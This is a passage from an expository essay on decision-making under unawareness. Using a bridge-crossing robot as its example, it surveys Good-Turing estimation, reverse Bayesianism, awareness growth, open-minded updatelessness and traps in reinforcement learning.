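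Schipper mainly aims to explain what it means for an agent to have such probabilities. The robot can't bet on a log jam it has never conceived of, but it can bet that the third trip will bring the same kind of event as the first, or that it will bring something new. These bets concern only which trips match. Three trips have five possible patterns: all three match, only one of the three pairs matches, or none match.

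Schipper assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility with a single probability distribution over these patterns. He proves that it then follows Pitman and Zabell's rule exactly when its bets meet four conditions:

- It is indifferent between bets on patterns that have the same number of groups of each size. For example, it values "the first two trips match and the third is new" the same as "the second is new and the third matches it".
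- It doesn't treat any pattern as impossible.
- The value of a bet on a known kind depends only on how often that kind has appeared and on the number of trips.
- The value of a bet on something new depends only on the number of kinds seen and the number of trips.

If the value of a bet on something new depends on the number of trips alone, α must be 0.

An observer can work out α and θ from the agent's choices. Suppose the first two trips brought different kinds of event and the third repeated the second. The agent values bets at their expected payoffs, and it would pay 0.50 for a bet that returns 1 if the fourth trip brings something new and 0.125 for a bet that returns 1 if the fourth trip repeats the first. These prices imply that α is 0.5 and θ is 1.

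The theorem gives a precise meaning to a probability of the unforeseen, which answers the complaint that no such probability could make sense. It doesn't show which α and θ an agent should have. The first condition is demanding because it requires the agent to treat its observations as made in similar circumstances. As Schipper remarks, every successful inventor will claim that the circumstances were special, while a funding agency that handles many projects in the same way has a better case for treating them as similar. The agent must also expect novelty from the start and believe that new kinds will never stop appearing.

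### Counting what has happened once

Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate the probability of something new directly from the data:

P(new kind next) ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

If any one of the 200 trips had come last, it would have been something new only if its kind appeared nowhere else in the record. The share of trips whose kind appears only once is therefore an estimate of how often the next trip brings something new, provided that the order of the trips doesn't matter.

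Suppose six kinds of event appear exactly once in the robot's record. A cow on the bridge might be one of them, but a fallen branch that has blocked the way nine times doesn't count. The estimate is 6/200 = 0.03. Crossing is then worth 70 − 170 × 0.03 = 64.9 and the detour 58.8, so the robot crosses. With 20 such kinds, the estimate is 0.10 and the robot takes the detour. The robot switches from crossing to the detour when the number of kinds rises from 15 to 16.

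The table compares the rules on two records of 200 trips. The first contains 30 kinds of event, of which six appeared once. The second contains 40 kinds, of which 20 appeared once. Pitman and Zabell's rule uses θ = 1.

| Estimate of the chance of something new | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| De Morgan | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Pitman and Zabell, α = 0.2 | 0.035 | 0.045 |
| Pitman and Zabell, α = 0.5 | 0.080 | 0.104 |
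| Good and Turing | 0.030 | 0.100 |

An agent with α set to 0.2 crosses on both records, and one with α set to 0.5 takes the detour on both. Only the Good-Turing estimate leads to different choices on the two records. If the data fit Pitman and Zabell's rule and α is above 0, the share of kinds seen only once approaches α in the long run. That share is 0.2 in the first record and 0.5 in the second. A robot that set α this way would get estimates of 0.035 and 0.104, close to the Good-Turing figures. Schipper's agent doesn't do this, because its α is part of its prior and stays fixed.

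The Good-Turing result is more secure for the robot with six one-off surprises than for the robot with 20. If the probability of such a surprise were really 1/13 per trip, about one in 200 records of 200 trips would contain six or fewer, but about one in seven would contain 20 or more. The robot with six therefore has good evidence that its probability is below the threshold, but the probability for the robot with 20 might easily be below it too.

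The count also depends on how finely the robot sorts its experiences. A rockfall and a mudslide that each happened once are two surprises, but if the robot files both under "landslide", it has seen that category twice and counts neither. Merging six of the 20 surprises into three pairs would lower the estimate from 0.10 to 0.07 and send the robot back over the bridge. The robot needs to settle its categories before it looks at the result. The categories should also suit the decision, since a cow and a burst log jam are both new but only the log jam is likely to affect the payoffs much.

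### A biased record

These estimates depend on the record being a fair sample, but agents don't discover hypotheses at random. They notice what they are looking for and what happens where they go. A robot that always takes the detour will learn almost nothing about surprises on the bridge.

Surprises that destroy the agent create the worst bias. Suppose that a log jam sweeps the robot away on one crossing in 50. Of 1,000 robots, about 18 would complete 200 crossings, and none of them would have recorded a log jam. Each survivor could compute a low Good-Turing estimate without any arithmetic error. The designers could correct this bias by counting the robots that didn't come back, so a fleet's record can be much better evidence than a single robot's.

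When the hypotheses come from thinking rather than from trips, the bias is harder to correct. As the previous section noted, DiGiovanni worries that people notice the hypotheses that interest them or their friends. A community that looks hard for hidden dangers will find more of them than hidden benefits, whatever the true proportion. A community may also find fewer surprises each year because it has stopped looking, which would lower the estimate even though just as much remains. People can know that such a bias exists without knowing how large a correction to make.

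A fair record can still come from the wrong conditions. Perhaps only eight of the robot's 200 trips took place during a flood. If none of those brought a surprise, the Good-Turing estimate for floods is zero, but eight trips are too few to make that estimate reliable. If the chance of a surprise were 1/13 per flooded trip, there would still be about a 53% chance of eight trips in a row without one. It would take 38 flooded trips to bring that chance below 5%. The robot can use the full record, which is mostly about dry weather, or only the flooded trips, which are too few, and no formula for counting surprises can determine which is better.

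### Which option the surprise favors

An agent could estimate the chance of a surprise perfectly and still not know which option the surprise would favor. The threshold of 1/13 assumes that a surprise would make crossing worse than the detour by 120. If a surprise were equally likely to make crossing better or worse than the detour by the same amount, crossing would remain the better option at any credence in a surprise below one.

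A record can help here if it includes how the robot's surprises turned out. Suppose that 12 of the 20 surprises made the bridge 150 worse than the road, and the other eight made the road 60 worse than the bridge. The average gap is (12 × 150 − 8 × 60)/20 = 66 in favor of the detour, and the threshold rises from 1/13 to 10/76, or about 0.13. The robot's credence of 0.10 is below this threshold, so it should now cross. But the robot took only one route on each trip, so it may have to guess what would have happened on the other.

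In *Bounded awareness, heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) use the direction of past surprises to defend the *precautionary principle*, the idea that an activity which threatens serious harm calls for precautions even before science has established the danger. Critics such as Cass Sunstein object that every option carries some risk, so a strong version of the principle would forbid everything, including doing nothing. Grant and Quiggin reply that the principle makes sense when one option is secure, meaning that its outcome doesn't depend on anything unlisted. Their strong form excludes every plan that experience suggests is open to unfavorable surprises. Staying on the bank is the only secure option in the robot's table, so the robot would stay.

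They evaluate the rule from the position of an outsider who knows the full game. The strong form beats naively maximizing expected utility only if the naive choice is really worth less than the secure one. Naive crossing is worth less than staying only when the unlisted column has a probability above 4/17, or about 0.24. Between that probability and 0.75, the detour is better than both, but the strong form excludes it.

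Grant and Quiggin accept that the strong form can be too conservative. Suppose a project looks worth 10, and a study costing 2 would reveal any hidden hazard. A planner who considers only known possibilities sees no value in the study, because no result the planner foresees would change the plan. The strong form also rules out the study, because the study might reveal a hazard and leave the planner 2 worse off than doing nothing.

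Grant and Quiggin's modified form permits a plan with a fallback that limits the loss. The planner pays for the study, goes ahead if it finds nothing, and cancels if it finds a hazard. If the chance of a hazard is π, this plan is worth 8(1 − π) − 2π, which is positive as long as π is below 0.8. More generally, they prove that when the fallback would lose less than the plan would gain without a surprise, the modified form does better than the strong form if the planner is more likely than not to avoid an unfavorable surprise.

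This use of the record is more convincing because it is modest. Grant and Quiggin say that their kind of induction doesn't produce well-defined probabilities, and the modified form needs only a rough judgment about whether a bad surprise is less likely than not. Their claim about the direction of surprises is also narrower here than the one Steele and Stefánsson attributed to them. They allow for favorable surprises, but expect experience to support unfavorable ones in the problems where people usually apply the principle. A regulator can then put the burden of proof on the developer by refusing any project without a study. The developer has a reason to pay for one if approval would be profitable enough.

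### Surprises from unfinished thinking

Some surprises come from facts the agent already had. *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026), an entry in the EA Forum competition, gives the example of someone who campaigns against eating beef. The campaigner knows that people who give up beef partly switch to smaller animals, and that smaller animals spend more days on factory farms per calorie. If a friend points out that the campaign may therefore increase the total number of days animals spend there, the campaigner gets no new evidence but has reason to change their mind. West proposes treating unawareness in general as the result of limited computation. An agent can then estimate how much further thinking is likely to change its view.

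Let *v* be the agent's current estimate of how much better option A is than option B, and let *V** be the estimate it would reach after unlimited thought. West assumes that the agent can't predict the direction of its own revisions, since a bookmaker could exploit any change it foresaw, as with the traveler's bets on the weather. A sequence of estimates with this property is called a *martingale*. Its successive changes are uncorrelated, so the variance of *V** around *v* equals the expected sum of the squares of all the changes still to come. West calls this sum *R*. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a given mean and variance, then gives

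P(further thought would reverse the ranking) ≤ *R* / (*R* + *v*²)

For the robot, crossing leads the detour by 10, so *v*² is 100. If *R* is also 100, the probability of a reversal could be as high as 0.5. If *R* is 5, the probability is at most 5/105, or about 0.05, and the robot may decide to stop deliberating.

The agent has to estimate *R* from its past revisions. West's most controversial assumption is that people tend to think first of the considerations they judge most important. Suppose the robot's last revision changed the difference by 4, and each later revision will be half the size of the one before. The squares of the remaining revisions are 4, 1, 0.25 and so on, and they add up to about 5.3. If every later revision were as large as the last, the sum would grow without limit and the bound would be useless. An unexpectedly large revision should raise the estimate of *R*, so thinking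 longer can leave the agent less sure that it has finished.

West compares this to Stockfish, a chess program that searches for longer if its preferred move keeps changing. In his example, the program switches moves on its 16th round of search, switches back on the 18th, and stops on the 20th, when its choice has stayed the same for three rounds. A commenter, Pedro Afonso, objected that such rules work in chess because new positions resemble the many games developers trained the program on, and that the real future may not resemble the past. West replied that the inequality holds for any distribution, but agreed that the estimate of *R* depends on the future resembling the past.

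The model works well for the robot that has the engineer's drawings, because everything it needs is already in its memory. The model works for the log jam only if the robot already knows facts that point to one, such as that a blocked river stops rising downstream. If it doesn't, more thought won't reveal the danger, and *R* leaves it out. West says that his bound covers only what the agent could conclude from the information it has, and that uncertainty about the facts may still be vast.

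His evidence for the ordering assumption makes this limit more serious. He argues that people who have thought hard about a question rarely discover a decisive point they could have worked out earlier. In his experience, the most convincing reversals depended on facts that nobody had at the time. If so, the bound leaves out the most important source of reversals. The derivation also starts from a single number *v*, and DiGiovanni denies that an agent with such coarse hypotheses has one. An agent that already has a best guess can use West's model to decide when to stop thinking, but the model doesn't show that an agent without a best guess should form one.

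### A delivery round and a decision of wide reach

An estimate of what is missing is most reliable when the next case comes from the same process as the recorded ones and the records include failures as well as successes. The categories need to be fixed in advance, and the count has to be far enough from the threshold that luck is unlikely to explain which side it falls on. The agent also needs some evidence of which option past surprises favored.

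A fleet of delivery robots could meet all of these conditions. Its designers could log every flooded crossing, include the robots that never came back, and send some robots by each route to compare the results. After a few hundred floods, they would know roughly how often something unlisted happens at a bridge and how much harm it does. They could then give every robot a credence for the catch-all, even if they couldn't predict the next surprise.

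A policy-maker considering solar radiation management, an untried proposal to cool the planet, can't build up a record like this, because earlier interventions in nature differ from it and from one another in ways that could matter. An impartial altruist faces a deeper difficulty, because nobody has ever observed the total consequences of any decision. People can still count how often a new argument changed their opinion about those consequences. That count may be a good reason to expect more changes of opinion, but none of the opinions, including the latest, has been tested against the actual consequences.

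## Revising beliefs and plans when a new hypothesis appears

An agent that knows how often it overlooks possibilities still has to decide what to do when it notices one. Suppose the robot is waiting on the bank when it realizes that the flood may have washed out the approach road to the bridge. It has seen nothing new, and its credences in "sound" and "weak" already add up to one. Any credence it gives the new hypothesis therefore has to come from those two, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine how much to take from each.

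### Expansion and refinement

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of awareness growth. In a *refinement*, the agent divides possibilities it already had. In an *expansion*, it adds a possibility that is incompatible with all of them. Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, explains the difference with an example from Richard Bradley. Someone expects tomorrow to be cloudy, rainy, snowy or sunny, and either hot or cold, which makes eight possibilities. If they then think of humidity, each possibility splits in two, making sixteen. If they instead think of mist, and mist rules out the other four kinds of weather, they have ten.

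Bradley thinks that people should keep their old credences as far as possible. Suppose someone gave a credence of 0.2 to a cold and cloudy day. After they think of humidity, their credences in a humid and a dry version of that day should still add up to 0.2. If they think of mist as a new possibility, they have to lower their credences in the other possibilities, but should keep the ratios between them the same. If they thought cold rain was four times as likely as cold snow, they should still think so.

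Neither change is conditioning on evidence. To condition on a proposition, an agent needs a prior credence in it, and this person had none in mist or humidity. They have also learned only that tomorrow might be misty, not that it will be. Adding mist with a credence of zero and then updating would leave it at zero. De Canson's refinement view doesn't help either, since the person still had no credences in the parts.

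### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for these cases comes from Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. If P is the agent's credence function before its awareness grows and P⁺ is the one after, then for any two of its old hypotheses *A* and *B*

P⁺(*A*) / P⁺(*B*) = P(*A*) / P(*B*)

Under reverse Bayesianism, an agent that adds new possibilities keeps the probability ratios among the old ones, just as conditioning keeps the ratios among the possibilities it doesn't rule out. Karni and Vierø derive reverse Bayesianism from axioms about choice. One axiom, invariant risk preferences, requires that an agent's ranking of lotteries with known odds doesn't depend on which other acts it is considering.

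Suppose the robot gives the washed-out road a credence of 0.15 and expects the payoffs in the table's third column, −100 for crossing and 20 for the detour. Its credences in the two old hypotheses shrink to 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68 and 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. Crossing is now worth 68 − 8.5 − 15 = 44.5, and the detour is worth 0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 20 = 54. The robot therefore switches from crossing to the detour, although it has observed nothing since it made its plan. If it later learned that the road was intact, conditioning would return its credences to 0.8 and 0.2.

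The rule doesn't determine the new hypothesis's probability, set here at 0.15. Because the rule keeps the old ratio, the robot's choice changes when that probability reaches 1/13, the same point as for the catch-all. A robot that gave the washed-out road a probability of 0.05 would also be following the rule, and it would cross.

Having a catch-all also doesn't settle how much probability an agent should give a new hypothesis. Schipper (2025), in *Confidence in the Prior and Reverse Bayesianism*, imagines someone who is drawing balls from an urn and gives a probability of 1/2 to red, 1/4 to blue and 1/4 to some new color, then draws a green ball. One permitted revision keeps red and blue unchanged and divides the remaining 1/4 into 1/16 for green and 3/16 for colors still unseen. But the person could also raise or lower the combined probability of green and the unseen colors, as long as red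 stays twice as likely as blue.

### When the ratios should move

The case for keeping the ratios is that thinking of a washed-out road gives an agent no reason to change its mind about the bolts in the bridge. Steele and Stefánsson object that new ideas sometimes do bear on old questions. They argue against a principle they call *awareness rigidity*, which requires an agent's new credences, conditional on one of its old possibilities being true, to match its old credences.

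In one counterexample to awareness rigidity, someone wonders whether the film at the local cinema is a thriller or a comedy, and has a credence of 0.5 that it is a thriller. They then realize that the difficulty of the film's language will also affect their enjoyment. They suspect that the cinema's owner prefers films with simple language, and they associate simple language with thrillers. If they give 0.8 to simple language, and think that 70% of films with simple language and 30% of the others are thrillers, their credence in a thriller should rise to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. Awareness rigidity requires it to stay at 0.5, because they have only refined their old possibilities.

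Steele and Stefánsson respond to such cases by restricting reverse Bayesianism. As Mahtani explains, their version requires the ratio between the probabilities of two old propositions to stay fixed only if the new possibility is incompatible with both, or if supposing it true would leave the ratio unchanged. The new possibility about language meets neither condition, so the filmgoer may revise the ratio.

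Mahtani tests this version with a pair of cases. In the first, a guest stays in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and gives the landlord and Bob a credence of 0.5 each. Since Bob is the only tenant the guest has thought of, "The singer is a tenant" also gets 0.5. Then it occurs to the guest that there might be another tenant. If every old ratio has to stay fixed, "Bob" and "a tenant" must remain equally likely, so the other tenant gets zero. The restricted rule avoids this. It keeps the landlord and Bob equally likely, so the guest can give them 0.4 each and the other tenant 0.2. The credence that the singer is a tenant then rises to 0.6, which seems right.

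In the second case, someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed. They believe the tails side always shows a lion, so they assign a credence of 0.5 to heads and 0.5 to the lion. They then realize that some of these coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. Heads, the lion and Stonehenge stand in the same logical relations as the landlord, Bob and the other tenant, so the restricted rule requires the credences in heads and the lion to stay equal, perhaps at 0.4 each, with 0.2 for Stonehenge. But the coin is still fair whatever picture is on the tails side, so the credence in heads should stay at 0.5 and the credence in Stonehenge should be taken entirely from the credence in the lion.

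Mahtani concludes that no refinement of reverse Bayesianism will avoid the problem. She proposes taking into account the agent's dispositions towards propositions it has not yet thought of. For example, the person with the coin was presumably always disposed to give heads a probability of 0.5, whatever the pictures were.

The robot's choice depends on the same distinction. So far, it has treated the washed-out road as a rival to both of its old hypotheses. Suppose it instead believes that floods wash out approach roads only where the bridge is also weak, because the same builders skimped on both. Then "weak" keeps its credence of 0.2 and splits, as "tails" did.

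| Where the 0.15 comes from | Sound | Weak, road intact | Road washed out | Cross | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both old hypotheses | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 44.5 | 54 |
| "Weak" only | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 62.5 | 54 |

The robot gives the new hypothesis the same credence in both rows, but takes the detour in one and crosses in the other. To know which row applies, it needs some knowledge of how roads and bridges fail, which the formula can't provide.

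### What the arguments for conditioning support

In *How Should your Beliefs Change When your Awareness Grows?*, Pettigrew (2022) adds a case in which the agent starts with no evidence. You know nothing about Jan's politics, so you give a credence of 1/3 each to her being a liberal, a centrist and a conservative. You then learn that liberals divide into classical liberals and ordoliberals. You might reasonably give each of the four positions 1/4, since you would have done so if you had known of all four at the start. Your credence that Jan is a liberal then rises from 1/3 to 1/2, and your credence that she is a conservative falls to 1/4.

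The original thirds came only from counting positions, so someone who accepted that method has a reason to count again, even if the number of names for liberals has no bearing on how many liberals there are. The robot's 0.8 is better supported if it came from examining the railings, because a washed-out road wouldn't make that examination less reliable.

Some philosophers think that an agent's evidence and the possibilities it is aware of determine exactly which credences it should have. On this view, an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility can work out its new credences from scratch, without relying on its old ones. Pettigrew writes for those who don't hold this view, and asks whether the standard arguments for conditioning also support a rule for awareness growth.

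One argument for conditioning, due to Peter Brown, compares plans for updating. Before any evidence comes in, the agent lists everything it might learn and chooses a posterior for each item. It will later face a decision and take the option with the highest expected utility under the posterior it then has. By the agent's present credences, a plan to condition has at least as high an expected utility as any other plan. But the agent can't include an item for a hypothesis it hasn't thought of, so the argument doesn't cover awareness growth as it stands.

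Pettigrew examines six arguments for conditioning on new evidence. When he adapts them to awareness growth, they support three different norms. One places no constraint on the new credences, another places modest constraints, and the third is so strict that he finds it implausible. He concludes that rationality constrains an agent's response to a new idea much less than its response to new evidence. Reverse Bayesianism could still be right in many cases, but its resemblance to conditioning is not enough to establish it.

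A small doubt about the old credences can also change their ratios. In an example adapted from Schipper, an agent is 0.9 confident that the right probability of rain is 1/2 and 0.1 confident that it is 2/3. It acts on whichever figure it finds more probable, so it uses 1/2. It then thinks of wind for the first time, which divides both rain and dry weather into windy and calm. Suppose it considers ten ways of dividing the first view, each with a weight of 0.09, and one way of dividing the second, with a weight of 0.10. The second view's single version now has the highest weight, so the agent's probability for rain jumps to 2/3. Each version keeps the ratio of rain to dry weather from the view it divides, but an observer would see the agent's ratio change from 1:1 to 2:1.

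The jump depends on the agent picking a single favorite view. If it averaged its views, its probability for rain would stay at about 0.517. Schipper argues more generally that an agent has little reason to trust its old ratios after discovering that the list behind them was defective. He thinks reverse Bayesianism suits ordinary discoveries better than transformative ones.

### Discoveries that come with evidence

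An agent often learns of a possibility and gets evidence about it at the same time. *Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont, 2021) gives the example of a patient whose symptoms could come from disease A, B or C, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The doctor then explains that C has two variants, C1 and C2, and that the patient's tests rule out C2. The patient can't condition on "not C2" because they never gave C2 a probability.

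Piermont's rule, *extended Bayesianism*, has two steps. The agent first extends its prior to cover the new distinctions without changing its probability for anything it had already considered. It then conditions on the evidence in the usual way. If the patient starts with probabilities of 1/2 for A, 1/4 for B and 1/4 for C, then splits C evenly into C1 and C2, each gets 1/8. Ruling out C2 leaves a total of 7/8, so the final probabilities are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C1.

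The patient chose to split C's probability evenly. If C2 had taken almost none of it, A would have stayed near 1/2, and if C2 had taken almost all of it, A would have risen to nearly 2/3. A stays twice as likely as B whatever the split, because the evidence doesn't rule out any part of either. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalize reverse Bayesianism in a similar direction by allowing a discovery to eliminate some of the old possibilities.

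Extended Bayesianism places almost no constraint on how an agent revises its beliefs when the evidence cuts across everything it had considered. Suppose the robot notices a yellow plate on the bridge and has never thought about plates before. If it decides that 50% of weak bridges and 1% of sound bridges have one, its credence in "sound" falls from 0.8 to about 0.07. If it swaps those percentages, its credence rises to about 0.995. Extended Bayesianism allows both revisions because it requires only that anything with a probability of zero stays at zero. Piermont considers this a merit because such evidence amounts to a paradigm shift, and its meaning depends on connections the agent has yet to make.

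A related difficulty, which philosophers call the *problem of old evidence*, arises when the evidence comes before the hypothesis. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's theory when Einstein showed that general relativity explained it. Most people think this supported Einstein's theory. But a fact that everyone already accepts has a probability of one, so conditioning on it can't raise the theory's probability.

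The robot meets this problem if it sees the river stop rising and thinks of a log jam only an hour later. It can go back to the credences it held before that observation, extend them to include a jam, and condition again. Extending its present credences and then conditioning would not help, because it is already certain of the observation. Suppose it judges that a jam deserved a credence of 0.02 before the observation. If the observation has probability 0.5 given a jam and 0.05 otherwise, the robot's new credence in a jam is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.049), or about 0.17. This is high enough for it to take the detour if a jam has the payoffs in the third column. The filmgoer did something similar with what they already knew about the cinema's owner.

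This method gives the robot a principled way to reach a number such as 0.15, but the result depends on the 0.02, which is a judgment about what it would have been reasonable to believe an hour ago. Hindsight could bias that judgment, because the robot makes it after seeing the river stop.

### Surprises in the laboratory

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people keep the ratios between their old probabilities when they learn of a new outcome. In the first experiment, 344 students in Germany watched 20 draws from an urn that held 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190 each. They then estimated the probability of each prize, with payments designed to reward honest answers. Next, the experimenters revealed a second urn and tipped its 15 balls into the first. Each new ball was worth 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others. The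 students then estimated the probabilities again.

Some students had heard at the start that the urn held "two and only two prizes", while others had heard that the experimenters might add new kinds of ball. In all four groups, the average ratio between the two original prizes hardly moved, with average changes between −0.039 and 0.016 compared with a true ratio of 0.67. The students' estimates for each original prize fell by about 0.08 to 0.14 on average, so they had not just repeated their first answers.

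Individual participants varied a good deal around these averages. Only 68 of the 343 in this comparison kept their ratio exactly constant. In three groups, about as many of the other ratios rose as fell. In the group that expected new balls and got the high prize, however, 61 ratios moved one way and 29 the other. So most groups showed no shared bias away from the rule, but few participants followed it exactly.

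The second experiment involved 174 students at Warwick Business School, who each made 30 draws from each of four virtual urns without knowing which colors they held. After every draw, they estimated the probability of each color seen so far and of any other color. When a third or fourth color appeared, the ratios between the estimates for the earlier colors did not change significantly in any of the 11 tests after correction for multiple testing. But many students had left all their old estimates unchanged, which keeps the ratios fixed even if they did not reason about them. Students also gave new colors more probability than they had reserved for unseen colors, which is inconsistent with ordinary Bayesian updating.

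Forewarning had little effect on how much room people left for surprises. Before the second urn appeared in the first experiment, 327 of the 344 students gave the two known prizes probabilities that added up to exactly one. Among the 193 who had heard that new balls might arrive, 182 did so. People seem to have left more room for surprises in the second experiment, where they had to give an explicit estimate for other colors. In an earlier draft of the study, Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2022) report that about a third still expected an unseen color after their last draw.

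A finding about what people do can't establish what they ought to do, but it suggests that people can approximately follow the rule. The first experiment is also an easy case for the rule, because adding new balls to an urn doesn't change the true ratio of the old ones, and nobody disputes that the estimated ratio should stay the same too. Neither experiment includes a case like Mahtani's coin, where the rule's defenders and critics disagree. The published version, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), adds a situation in which a new regime may have replaced the old one, and people eventually abandoned their old model altogether. This fits the critics' view that the ratios should be kept only if the discovery leaves the basis for them intact.

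### Plans with missing branches

In standard theory, an agent can plan all its actions in advance. It draws a tree of everything that might happen and chooses an action for each branch, and that action is still the best one when the agent reaches the branch. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) shows why this fails for an agent that expects to discover new things. Discoveries can add branches anywhere in the tree, and the agent can't choose actions for branches it can't yet describe.

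Vierø's agent makes the best plan it can and uses an estimate for the rest. Its utility at a given time is

V = u(now) + E[β × u(next) + β² × u(the period after) + …]

Here β is the weight the agent gives to a period compared with the one before, and E is an average over the possibilities the agent is aware of, including the possibility of discovering something. The terms for later periods are estimates, because the agent knows it may value things differently once it is aware of more. Vierø's axioms keep the problem manageable by letting the agent treat consequences it can't yet tell apart as a single unknown.

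The robot could allow for new hypotheses when it plans its trip. If it considers only its listed hypotheses, listening for a creak and then choosing a route is worth 80. Suppose it estimates a 10% chance of thinking of a new hypothesis on the way, and a value of 40 if it does. Setting out is then worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. If a new hypothesis does occur to it, it plans only to choose again at that point.

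An agent like this is consistent looking forward but not necessarily looking back. After a discovery, it may abandon its plan while still believing the plan was right given what it was aware of at the time. Vierø applies the model to an investor who may encounter kinds of dividend nobody has seen before. Each discovery changes the investor's expectations about later periods as well as the current one, so asset prices fluctuate more than they would if awareness never grew.

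Reverse Bayesianism applies after a discovery, whereas Steele and Stefánsson think an agent can do more beforehand. Their principle of *awareness reflection* requires its present credence in a proposition to equal the average of the credences it expects to have once its awareness has grown:

P(*A*) = P(P₁) × P₁(*A*) + … + P(Pₙ) × Pₙ(*A*)

where P₁ to Pₙ are the credence functions it might then have. The bets on the traveler's weather, described earlier, are the kind of sure loss that supports this principle. If the robot had been certain that it would soon think of something and give it 0.15, it should have reserved 0.15 for the catch-all already. With the same payoffs, it would have chosen the detour before it thought of the road. A robot that expected no discovery would have violated nothing by planning to cross, and the principle would not determine how it should respond when the idea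 came.

This division fits Steele and Stefánsson's general view that an unexpected discovery can have radical and unpredictable effects, while expecting a discovery has fairly orderly ones.

Growing awareness causes particular trouble for agents that commit in advance. An *updateless* agent follows the policy that looked best from its prior, even after it learns which branch it is on. The infra-Bayesian agent that pays Omega 100 dollars after the coin lands heads behaves this way. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Mace, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) describes two responses to discovering a new hypothesis. A *closed-minded* agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan, which is consistent but clearly undesirable if the prior left out something important. An *open-minded* agent revises its prior and uses it to work out which policy it should have committed to from the start.

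Suppose the coin has landed heads, and only now does the agent consider that Omega might never pay anyone. If *q* is its revised prior probability that Omega keeps its word, the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × *q* × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 dollars before the toss. This is positive as long as *q* is above one in 10,000, so the open-minded agent still pays unless it is almost certain that Omega wouldn't keep its word. The closed-minded agent pays no matter how much it now doubts Omega.

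## The cost and benefit of caution when errors cannot be undone

An agent can revise its beliefs after a discovery only if it survives the discovery. If the robot first learns about the log jam when the river sweeps it away, no rule for adding hypotheses will help it. So it has to decide beforehand how much expected gain to give up for protection against dangers that its hypotheses leave out.

With the assumed payoffs, the detour is worth the 10 it gives up once the unlisted column has a probability above 1/13, but those payoffs cover only one trip. Suppose the robot has 100 more deliveries to make, each worth 60, and a burst log jam would destroy it on the bridge but not on the road. Crossing the bridge then also puts 6,000 in future deliveries at risk. This raises the gap between the two options in the unlisted column from 120 to 6,120, so the detour is better once that column's probability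 is above 10/6,130, or about 0.0016.

### Traps

A *trap* is an action or state whose bad result no later choice can undo. Kosoy (2019) gives a minimal example in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*. In one environment, an agent earns 1 in every round as long as it takes action *a*. If it ever takes action *b*, it moves to a state where it earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in has no reason to prefer either action, and whatever rule it follows, its regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two.

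An untried action could lead to paradise or disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. A complete list of hypotheses doesn't protect the agent, because both possibilities can be on the list.

Most guarantees about learning do not account for errors that cannot be undone. Some assume that the agent can always recover from a mistake, and others assume that someone periodically resets it. A third kind measures regret only from the agent's current position, so it ignores the harm done by earlier choices. Many of the algorithms behind these guarantees keep trying actions at random, so they eventually enter every trap they come across. The inductive agents described earlier have a similar weakness, because they can reject a promise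 only by testing it.

Even a very modest standard of success can expose an agent to irreversible harm. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected future reward eventually approaches the best still achievable from its current situation. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that such an agent will, with probability one, end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. They call the second outcome incapacitation because a real-world agent would have to lose much of its power to act before it became unable to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that no course of action in the agent's actual environment would bring nearly perfect rewards forever.

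The proof uses environments that the agent can't rule out. Suppose the agent has tried some course of action *n* times and never tries it again. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen, but one more attempt there would bring perfect rewards forever. An asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in that environment too, so it has to make the attempt. The same argument applies for every *n*, so the agent tries everything infinitely often, as long as the opportunity keeps coming up. If each attempt at something dangerous has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007.

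AIXI, which maximizes expected reward, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified Bayesian agent that chooses between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5. The second gives 0 until some unknown round, possibly the first, and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to it always giving 0. The agent maximizes the expected weighted average of its rewards, with each reward weighted 0.9 times as much as the one before. A failed test followed by a permanent return to the first action is worth 0.45. The second action has a 0.25 chance of giving 1 from the start, so testing it immediately is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for always taking the first action. After a failed test at round 100, the probability that the second action will never give 1 is 102/103. Another test is then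 worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops testing the second action, even if it would have started giving 1 at round 500.

An agent that wants to survive in a dangerous world has to leave some options untried, even though they might be excellent. Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and he never tested the idea. For a Bayesian agent, the prior determines which options go untried.

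### A hidden catastrophe

An agent that relies entirely on its prior can lose a lot if the prior is wrong. Aryal and colleagues measured this loss by comparing their infra-Bayesian agent with Bayesian ones in what they call a trap bandit, which has two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, unlike a safe one, the arm that gives rewards more often also has a small chance of causing a loss of 1,000 on each pull.

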